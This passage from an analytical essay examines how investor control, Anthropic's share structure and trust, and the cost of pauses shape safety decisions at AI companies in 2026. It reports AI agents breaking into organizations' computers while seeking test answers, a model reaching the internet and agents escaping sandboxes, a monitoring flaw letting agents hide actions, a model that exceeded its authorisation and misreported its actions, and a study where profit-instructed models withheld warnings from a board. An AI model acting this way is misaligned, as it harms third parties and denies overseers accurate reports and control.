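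Such a contract leaves the company free to run extra tests during a short delay, since it has to pay for the computing in any case, but it removes the option of a long pause. Jensen wanted ordinary debt to stop managers from building empires, whereas a computing contract commits the company in advance to expand. A manager who signs one has used her freedom to expand the company, and she leaves herself or her successor less freedom to slow down.

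### AI systems with a profit objective

Investors usually have less control over decisions made lower in a company, because employees have some discretion. An analyst who thinks a problem is serious can report it to the board even if her manager would rather proceed with the launch. If the company replaces her with an AI system instructed to maximize profit, the investors' objective may govern decisions that nobody could previously supervise.

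*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested this with eight language models. Each model acted as an assistant to the finance chief and board of a fictional maker of cleaning products. It read one document containing an ambiguous warning and decided what to report. In one document, accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the company's safety coordinator pointed out that the total was still below the threshold for telling the board. Some runs included a paragraph that made profit the primary objective but also warned against missing serious risks. There were 3,600 trials, and a panel of three AI models scored the answers. One of the three was also among the eight tested.

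The profit instruction raised the share of answers that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points and lowered the share that recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models mentioned the risk in their written reasoning in more than 99% of runs, so they had not overlooked it. But they used financial arguments to dismiss it in 36.1% of runs with the profit instruction, compared with 24.2% without it.

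A follow-up with four of the models tried other objectives and left out the warning about unnecessary reports.

| Objective in the instructions | Change in answers that dismissed the risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Growth | +9.7 |
| Efficiency | +9.7 |
| Profit | +8.3 |
| Sound business judgment | +7.2 |
| Profit and safety together | +6.4 |
| Safety alone | +0.6 |

These results are too close together to rank, except for the one with safety as the only objective. Profit therefore had no special effect. Almost any business objective made the models less cautious about a doubtful warning, and adding safety to the profit objective didn't clearly prevent this.

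The effect also varied widely between models. It was about 21 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and close to zero for three models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. All eight models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. In a small preliminary test, o4-mini's shift almost disappeared when it did more reasoning before answering. When the danger was unmistakable, every model reported it regardless of its instructions.

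An AI company might use its models to sort test results before they reach executives. Many warnings about a new model are ambiguous, and an in-house expert can often suggest a harmless explanation. If the experiment is a fair guide, a profit objective would keep about 14 of every 100 such warnings from the board. The directors would be as legally free to delay as before, and shareholders would tolerate the same loss, but the directors would have less reason to delay because they would not know about the problem.

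### Why the findings conflict

Slack can allow neglect as well as caution. Managers who prefer a quiet life may put off repairs or fail to find out why workers keep getting hurt, and a demanding owner makes them address these problems. The companies in the buyout study probably became safer partly for this reason. Managers may also use slack to build more factories than shareholders want, and activist investors seem to have reduced pollution largely by cutting production. Whether investor control makes a company safer therefore depends on how much of its slack was going to neglect and expansion rather than caution.

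It also depends on whether owners can see what an accident costs. Suppose a warehouse company has 1,000 injuries a year, each costing it $20,000. A $1 million training program that prevents a tenth of them saves $2 million, and the saving shows up in the next year's accounts. An owner who cares only about money would insist on it. Now suppose a different precaution also costs $1 million a year and removes a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a catastrophe. A manager who drops it has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one, and her profits look better every year, so investors can't distinguish her from a manager who has found a genuine saving.

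Outside enforcement can penalize companies for some of these risks before an accident happens. Gilje and Wittry found that when the mine-safety regulator moved inspectors farther from certain coal mines, violations and output both rose at the mines with listed owners, but they found no such change at privately owned mines. The listed companies' managers were apparently responding to the chance of getting caught. Unions, insurance premiums and government contracts seem to have had a similar deterrent effect on companies straining to meet earnings forecasts.

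Outages and data leaks at an AI company are like the warehouse injuries in that they happen often enough for accountants to estimate their cost, and customers complain about them. There is no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened. Tighter investor control would therefore probably reduce everyday failures but also weaken the restraint that protects the public from rare disasters. Anyone who judged the company by its number of incidents would think it was becoming safer. More miners died after coal mines moved to listed owners, even though reported injuries and fines did not change significantly.

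## Who can slow down an AI company

Investors can tighten control only over managers they can threaten. At the largest AI developers, investors can rarely use their votes to do this, because founders hold most of the votes or a body with a public mission helps choose the directors. Managers at these companies still depend on employees, who can resign, computing suppliers, who can insist on payment, and lenders, who can refuse to lend.

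Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the easiest company to examine because it had to publish a prospectus before listing its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026.

### Votes and board seats at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of stock. They separate votes from money more thoroughly than most of the devices Means found in 1929.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
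|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and employees | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote | Yes |
| F | The seven founders jointly, as a single share | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, as a single share | Election of four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly suppliers and other business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
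| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |

The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are the seven founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board. Each founder has one vote on how to cast the share, so any four can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the share's voting weight stays at 50.1% however many new shares the company issues. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of the Class A holders. The arrangement starts to wind down only after there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, and it ends 450 days later.

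The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder will hold 3.2% of Class A shares after the listing, carrying 1.6% of the general vote. With the special share, the seven founders have about 61% of that vote, enough to choose three directors and defeat any shareholder proposal. Anthropic told investors that the structure could make it harder to carry out an unwanted merger or remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Activist campaigns and takeover bids therefore put little pressure on the founders.

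The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has five positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. They don't run the company, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They can only elect directors who might do so.

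The trust's majority on the board is also thin. One of its four seats requires additional approval, and if that seat stayed empty, the trust and the shareholders would have three directors each. Daniela Amodei sits on the board's nominating committee, which receives advance notice of new trustees. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such committees, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board.

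Foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe than in the United States, are a rough precedent for the trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research that found these companies fairly profitable, and best run when the foundation's directors saw themselves as something like owners. Trustees on one-year terms may never come to see themselves that way.

### How the founders could end the trust

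If Anthropic's founders want a pause, it is hard for anyone else at the company to stop it. Shareholders can't outvote the founders, and the trust's directors could remove the chief executive but would have little reason to remove someone for being careful. A pause is less secure if only the trust's directors want it, because founders and shareholders can abolish the trust.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, described trustees who would gain the power to elect most of the board over time. An early criticism, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule the trustees and that Anthropic had not published the details. In June 2026, Fortune still reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement.

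Since the listing, dissolving the trust has required the consent of all seven founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Outside investors therefore can't dissolve it on their own, and any one founder can block its dissolution. But the law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees. Such an alliance could take away the power of the trust's directors if they wanted to hold a model back for two more months of tests.

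The number of allies the founders would need depends on which shares count. If the Class F share counts in full, they already have a majority, but if only Class A shares count, they have about 22% and need roughly 28% more. Tallarita and the newsletter thezvi, which went through the prospectus in detail, both describe employees as part of the coalition, which suggests that the Class F share alone is not enough.

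Employees could supply most or all of the votes the founders need for a majority. NPR puts the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, which is nearly a third of the Class A stock at the first day's closing price of $97.17. If none of that equity belongs to the founders and all of it can vote, the founders and employees together have just over half the votes. Some of it is probably options or shares that employees have not yet received, so the founders might also need votes from outside investors.

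The employees' Class E shares could also matter, because Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. thezvi says employees get these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. An employee who has given her stock away has less to gain personally from an early launch, although she may still want her chosen charity to have more money.

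Almost nobody outside the company can sue to enforce the trust's terms. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the eligible votes for a year and must keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. If the eligible votes are essentially the Class A shares, a 10% stake was worth about $73 billion at the close of the first day of trading. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, but their Class N shares normally have no vote. Anyone who first bought shares at the listing would have to wait until November 2027 to sue. By contrast, a stockholder with only $2 million of shares can sue over the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit.

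The company, the voting trustees and Founder LLC can also sue. This does not close a gap that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* identified in the original design. Shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company but have little reason to sue trustees who let it release something dangerous and profitable.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has been fairly open that it might lose shareholders' money. It warned shareholders that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which cites an early copy of the filing. The company also told them that pursuing its public benefit might mean delaying or abandoning opportunities. The founders asked future shareholders not to treat buying the stock as just an investment transaction,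 according to the Greek outlet Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*.

Yet the founders also describe the mission as a competitive advantage that helps them recruit, and the prospectus is less clear about how much profit they would give up. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and will not slow its development alone, beyond letting in outside evaluators. It also tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own research. Dario Amodei sounded firmer on the day of the listing, when he promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe and would not give in to business or political pressure.

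Shareholders will struggle to check either version against the accounts. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* found no figure for safety spending in the draft prospectus. Anthropic had said separately that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July. Shareholders can't easily object to a safety budget they can't see, but they also can't tell if managers have cut it.

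### What a $20 billion loss costs a founder

Anthropic's founders can afford to be careful. Each holds about 240 million shares, worth $23.3 billion at the first close. The company's market value that day was about $1.3 trillion counting the shares already issued, or $1.75 trillion by the measure in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. Each founder therefore owns between 1.3% and 1.8% of the company and would lose between $270 million and $360 million if a delay lowered its value by $20 billion.

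That is at most 1.5% of his holding. On the second day of trading the shares fell to $88.91, which cost each founder about $2 billion. The founders have also pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. The pledge is voluntary, but for a founder who intends to honor it, only $54 million to $72 million of the loss would come from money he planned to keep.

The seven founders together would bear about $1.9 billion to $2.5 billion of the loss, and other owners would bear the rest. The founders have about 61% of the general vote but would bear only roughly a tenth of the financial loss from caution, which is Jensen and Meckling's discount on a large scale. They would bear the same share of the loss from an expensive mistake, such as a data center that Anthropic turned out not to need.

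Employees face the same percentage loss on their shares. Their equity averages almost $44 million each, though holdings vary very widely, and a $20 billion loss would take about $500,000 to $670,000 from an average holding. A person that rich could afford to accept the loss, or to resign in protest if the company released something dangerous. But a researcher who joined recently may have most of her wealth in shares she can't yet sell, which would give her a strong reason to resent a delay.

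### How long Anthropic could afford a pause

Even founders who accept the loss have to keep paying for computing power. Zinner reports that Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* lists several of the largest non-cancellable deals as of October, including $120.5 billion owed to a subsidiary of SpaceX, $114.5 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon.

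Anthropic also has a lot of cash. According to thezvi, it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on June 30. Zinner puts the net proceeds of the listing and a private sale alongside it at about $117 billion. An estimate of how long this money would last needs a few assumptions:

- Anthropic starts with $249 billion, the sum of those two amounts.
- After the first year it pays its remaining commitments in equal parts over nine years.
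- Staff and other costs are $20 billion a year, somewhat more than the first-half accounts imply.
- Nobody provides new money or releases it from a contract.

Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year.

| Revenue during the pause | Cash used in the first year ($bn) | Cash used in each later year ($bn) | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $67 billion a year | 24 | 45 | About 6 years |
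| Falls by half | 57 | 79 | About 3.4 years |
| Stops completely | 91 | 112 | About 2.4 years |

Anthropic can easily afford a delay of a few months, so a shortage of cash wouldn't stop the founders from choosing one. Even if every customer stopped paying, a ten-week delay would use about $17 billion, or 7% of the company's cash. Holding back one new model while selling the existing ones would cost much less. The listing helped because it brought in money that Anthropic doesn't have to repay.

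A lasting slowdown would be harder for Anthropic to afford. Its estimated costs from the second year are $112 billion a year, so revenue would have to rise by about two-thirds to cover them. Customers might also leave during a long pause. The five largest customers provide about a quarter of revenue, and many customers can stop spending at any time. The estimate is least reliable for the later years, because the payments may not be spread evenly and Anthropic could resell computing capacity it did not need.

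### OpenAI's board and its staff

OpenAI once had a board with more legal freedom than Anthropic's. It began as a nonprofit funded by donations, and when it needed more capital, it set up for-profit subsidiaries that the nonprofit controlled. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes how OpenAI limited investors. They had no say in choosing the nonprofit's directors, they agreed to cap their profits at up to a hundred times their investment, and the company advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". A nonprofit has no shareholders, so typically only its directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of duty.

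None of this protected OpenAI's board in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman and then had to take him back because employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year and supplied its computing power. Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman soon left the board, and their replacements came mostly from senior positions in government and the technology industry.

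The *Harvard Law Review* chapter calls employees and suppliers with a stake in future profits "superstakeholders". They did not need votes, because the board was free to accept almost any financial loss but could not run a laboratory without researchers. In the terms used earlier, the staff overruled the directors by lowering F, the loss the company could survive. The law and the owners' formal rights did not change.

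Altman's dismissal is imperfect evidence about whether a board can slow a company down for safety, since the board did not dismiss him to delay a particular model. A former director said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Employees might react differently to a board that published a frightening test result and asked for ten more weeks. They might also have backed the board against Altman if he had wanted to slow down.

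OpenAI has since turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, which is now a foundation. The restructuring included an agreement with state attorneys general in October 2025. A critic quoted in Fortune said that if OpenAI's structure made it harder to go public at a good price, it would be no surprise if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary papers to go public, but Altman said in September that the company had delayed the listing.

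A similar fight at Anthropic would probably go differently, because the founders have stayed together and would start with most of the votes. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei against the other founders' wishes, the founders could threaten to leave with much of the staff, as Altman's supporters did, and could also try to dissolve the trust. If the founders disagreed among themselves, the trust would be much stronger.

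### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Anthropic's other large American competitors have no body like the trust or the foundation. Alphabet owns Google and its AI laboratory, and SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the Grok models.

| Company | Who has the votes | Economic stake of those people | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders, about 61% of the general vote | About 9% to 13% together | The board, where the trust elects four of seven directors |
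| OpenAI | The nonprofit foundation | A significant stake, alongside investors and staff | The board, under the foundation's control |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, about half together | Much smaller than their share of the votes | The board, which the two founders can largely choose |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, a majority | Much smaller than his share of the votes | In practice, only Zuckerberg |
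| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Large | Probably nobody without Musk's agreement |

Super-voting shares protect their holders from other shareholders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Zuckerberg's shares at Meta would let him cancel a dangerous model, but he can also use them to resist investors who want more caution. For years Meta pushed back against shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times.

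Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not one of its founders, so he has more reason than Zuckerberg to worry about his job. He could probably order a long delay if Page and Brin supported it. But their control hasn't reliably kept Google out of trouble. The company went public in 2004 with the motto "Don't be evil". In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission accused it of breaching consumers' privacy, and a second privacy case the next year ended in a $22.5 million penalty, a record at the time. Google settled both cases without admitting wrongdoing.

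SpaceX's June 2026 listing concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times. The company's position is unusual because Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, owes a SpaceX subsidiary $120.5 billion for computing power. If Anthropic paused and kept paying, SpaceX would receive the money while xAI gained time to catch up.

### Where the pressure comes from

Anthropic's public shareholders can't dismiss anyone, but they can sell their shares. Tallarita expects the share price to react to safety decisions that hurt profits. A falling price makes researchers with stock poorer and more likely to leave, so shareholders can put pressure on managers even without effective votes. Employees are therefore probably the strongest check on Anthropic's founders. Not all employees push for speed, and one researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling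 with people's lives.

Suppliers have no general vote, but their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it misses a payment. AMD, for example, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic took delivery of its chips and put them to use, so a slower build-out would have delayed the money. Zinner points out that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Google's interests are mixed, since it sells Anthropic computing power, owns 13.4% of it and competes with it. Lenders have little hold over a company with $249 billion in cash, but they would matter more if a slowdown lasted several years, and Anthropic's bonds are already rated one notch below investment grade.

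OpenAI's managers have to worry about their staff for the same reason. They also can't ignore investors, whatever the charter says about investors' votes, because the company depends on regular fundraising. The attorneys general can counter these pressures by holding OpenAI to the 2025 agreement.

Alphabet and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising profits, so neither suppliers nor lenders could easily force them to hurry. At Alphabet, Pichai has to satisfy the company's two founders. Zuckerberg and Musk need to keep enough good researchers and stay out of trouble with the courts, but either could order a year's delay and remain in charge, or refuse a delay that most of his shareholders wanted.

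## What AI companies gave up for safety in 2026

No large AI company paused for close to a year in 2026. The longest delay with a known end lasted about four months, and most lasted a few weeks. These delays support the argument about managerial slack only if they cost shareholders more than they saved. That is hard to establish because most followed incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' computers, and an owner who cared only about returns would also have wanted to stop and fix the problem.

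| What the company held back | For how long | Would an owner who cared only about returns have done the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: release of its Mythos model | February to June | Probably not for the full four months |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks in August | Probably |
| Anthropic: outside tests of hacking ability, and some training environments | Several weeks in the summer | Almost certainly |
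| Meta: a Muse model | Unclear | Cannot tell |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 | Probably |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended, from late September | Cannot tell |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Cannot tell |

### Pauses after the break-ins

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models, while looking for the answers to a test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google.

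In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. It also moved resources to safety work, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then stopped both training its most capable models and using them internally. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it next had teams of agents try to escape from its closed research environments, and some succeeded. OpenAI repaired the flaws they had found and resumed training on October 1. It chose not to resume training the model that had reached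 the internet, so it also gave up whatever that model would have earned.

The hypothetical $1 trillion company lost $2 billion per week of delay. At that rate, the August pause would have cost $4 billion and the September pause about $3 billion. If another serious break-in would cost the company $100 billion in lost customers, lawsuits and new restrictions, a $3 billion pause would break even by lowering the chance of a break-in by 3 percentage points.

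A reduction of that size is easy to believe given OpenAI's record. By late October the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Australia's deputy prime minister had called one breach "utterly unacceptable". An owner who cared only about returns would probably have ordered both pauses, though outsiders can't tell whether executives, directors or worried researchers first asked for them.

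Such an owner might still have stopped the repairs too early. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that in a review earlier in the year they had found a flaw that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Customers and governments can see that a company has paused but can't easily see whether the repairs worked, so the company has less financial reason to pay for the last and hardest repairs.

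Anthropic's summer pause probably cost its shareholders very little. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, the company announced on July 30 that its models had hacked three organizations. It halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Neither the evaluations nor the environments earned much revenue directly, and another break-in could have led to a lawsuit, so almost any owner would have agreed to the pause. The public may have lost something when the evaluations stopped, because companies use them to find out what their models could do to other people's computers.

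Meta disclosed in August that its Muse AI had hacked another company during a security test. In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He has most of the shareholder votes, so he didn't need other shareholders' agreement. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, which gave him a reason to make the delay sound important. Nobody can estimate what Meta gave up without knowing how long the delay was or when the model was originally due for release.

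### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's halt of the GPT-6.1 Astra rollout could cost the company more than its pauses, because the halt had no set end. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but stopped the rollout on September 28 after its researchers raised safety concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its actions to users, according to Hindustan Times.

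Both faults would bother customers. A business that asks an agent to tidy a database doesn't want it to change the payroll system too and leave that out of its report. Up to a point, then, holding the model back is like fixing the leaking coding assistant, which shareholders would insist on. OpenAI sacrificed something for safety only if the model was good enough to sell but still too dangerous to release to the public, and its explanation doesn't show whether that was the case. OpenAI also had other models to sell in the meantime, including one it had released on September 22.

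Altman gave safety as his reason for keeping OpenAI off the stock market in 2026, another costly decision. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives a more ordinary reason, that OpenAI wanted to see how investors received the first listings. Both may be true. Elhauge worried that executives who sacrificed profit would protect themselves in court by calling it good business. After a year of alarming incidents, though, an executive may gain more by claiming that a sound business decision was a sacrifice.

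### Four months of Mythos

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is the best candidate for restraint that cost shareholders money, partly because it came before the July disclosures. The company held the model back from February to June, and in April called it too dangerous for the public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical commentary on Anthropic's safety announcements, quotes an October post in which Dario Amodei said Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

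A lead is valuable because customers move quickly to new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. In Gan's main scenario, each month of delay costs a laboratory 2.75% of its expected payoff, or 11% over four months. Anthropic's last private funding round valued it at $965 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. At that rate, the hold would have cost Anthropic about $106 billion.

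That estimate is almost certainly too high. Gan's figure is for slower research, and a company can continue its research while it holds back a finished model. Anthropic's sales also showed no sign of a loss, growing by 145% in the second quarter, in the middle of the hold. But sales might have grown faster with Mythos on the market, and a tenth of the estimate would still be more than $10 billion.

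The hold also protected shareholders to some extent. Anthropic has told investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and a disaster in the spring could have ruined its plans to go public. If a disaster would have cost the company $100 billion, a hold that cost $10 billion was worth it to shareholders only if it lowered the chance of disaster by at least 10 percentage points, which seems like a lot for one model. An owner who cared only about returns might have waited a few weeks for better safeguards, but probably not four months.

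This conclusion depends heavily on Amodei's own account of the lost lead, which he gave in the month Anthropic published its prospectus. It also provides little evidence of how much loss investors would accept in a bad year, because the company's value was rising fast and investors have little reason to replace managers who are making them a lot of money.

### Six weeks before the next model

On November 30, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model, and to improve its alignment, or how well it follows human intentions and values. Amodei said no incident had prompted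 the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's model, a six-week delay costs a $1.3 trillion company about $4.5 billion if the only loss is that profits arrive later, at 0.25% a month, and about $49 billion at the main scenario's 2.75% a month. The true cost is probably well below $49 billion, because OpenAI also paused twice, for nearly four weeks in total, so Anthropic would have lost less ground to it.

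Protecting the weights is also in shareholders' interest. If a theft would destroy a fifth of Anthropic's value, or $260 billion, the delay would pay for itself by reducing the chance of theft by about 2 percentage points at the lower cost, or 19 points at the higher one. Only the smaller reduction is plausible, so whether the delay was a sacrifice depends on its actual cost, which nobody has measured.

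Some critics doubt that much changed. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knows the original date and that it alone will decide when the work is good enough. Meanwhile, the company released new versions of two models on November 9. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

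The best evidence for the delay is that Anthropic had already told investors about it. The company said in its October prospectus that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to guard against model theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Even Tech Trenches accepts that the company rescheduled something, since a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits.

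But the earlier disclosure makes the delay a poor test of public shareholders' tolerance. They knew about the delay before they bought, so they could pay less for their shares if they expected it to hurt profits. An unexpected extension in January would be a better test, because shareholders would bear the cost without having had that chance.

Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). A hundred people are only about 2% of its staff, but they come from the teams that produce its main product. The move is also harder to fake than a change to a secret schedule, because the people involved know whether it happened.

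The other step is that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This slows Anthropic only slightly, since if a new model lets researchers work 20% faster, they lose less than three days of progress by waiting. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would mean losing 12 to 18 days of progress on the same assumption.

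Restraint can also recoup its cost by helping a company recruit and keep researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that competitors became more interested in those practices when candidates who turned them down gave this reason. By November some safety researchers had broken with the company, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. An owner who cared only about returns might have accepted a six-week delay to keep valuable researchers from leaving.

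Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, partly agrees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that aren't obvious. The November delay could be a loss Anthropic accepted to do the right thing or a decision that circumstances forced.

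### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened on November 30, adding over $70 billion to the value of a company worth more than $1 trillion. If the announcement of the delay caused the rise, investors thought the delay was good for profits, and Amodei didn't need managerial slack to order it.

The announcement of the delay may not have caused much of that day's move in Anthropic's share price. MSCI, a firm whose stock indexes many funds copy, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of the day, so those funds had to buy the shares. Rumors had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors already knew about most of the delay from the prospectus. The shares were also volatile enough to hide a real cost, since they had fallen 8.5% on their second day of trading without any similar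 announcement.

Investors reacted very differently when Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, many of them in technology, lost more than $600 billion in value on September 14 and 15. Traders feared that slower development would mean less spending on chips, according to Hindustan Times. Share prices recovered after Amodei and Altman stressed that their companies would not cut investment. Enthusiasm about Meta's Muse assistant also helped.

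That fall mostly reflected concern about suppliers' sales, so it doesn't measure what a delay costs an AI company. Two executives still reassured the market that they would not cut spending on computing, even though their own companies had no listed shares. A company that slows its next model but spends just as much on computing can use the spare capacity for safety work, or to serve customers and prepare the model after that.

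Some outsiders see the calls for caution as a way to attract investors. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, argued that the largest laboratories could shut out smaller competitors by presenting themselves as the safest choice. If investors agree with him, moderate restraint raises the share price and survives tighter investor control, but a delay long enough to lose customers would do neither.

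### A promise and a warning

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to wait until Anthropic was confident its systems were safe and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," Hindustan Times reported. Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that its precautions might let less careful rivals improve their models faster, according to Yeni Şafak.

The two statements are consistent, since one describes a cost and the other promises to accept it. But Anthropic also told investors that staying at the frontier inherently involves a steady flow of overlapping releases, and it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown. The promise sets no test for confidence, so an executive who gave in to business pressure could sincerely say she was confident. It is also voluntary, and in February Anthropic had dropped an earlier written pledge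 to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

In an interview the same day, Amodei compared recent progress in AI to a car that can suddenly go 200 miles an hour instead of 60, and said Anthropic was choosing to drive at 90, according to the Los Angeles Times. By that rough measure, the company is giving up more than half of its possible speed. METR, however, found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which would be 120 miles an hour on the same scale. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, or 78 to 180 miles an hour, so 90 is possible. Outsiders have no way to check the 200 figure, so they can't verify how much speed Anthropic is giving up.

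The prospectus also gives a business reason for caution. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier laboratory could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. This gives each laboratory's owners some reason to pay for safety, but less than the industry as a whole has. Suppose an accident at one of four laboratories would cost each of them $100 billion, and one laboratory could lower the chance of it by 1 percentage point for $2 billion. Its shareholders would refuse, because their expected saving would be only $1 billion. The expected saving across all four laboratories would be $4 billion, so an investor who owned equal shares of all of them would want the precaution.

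### Six percent of research computing

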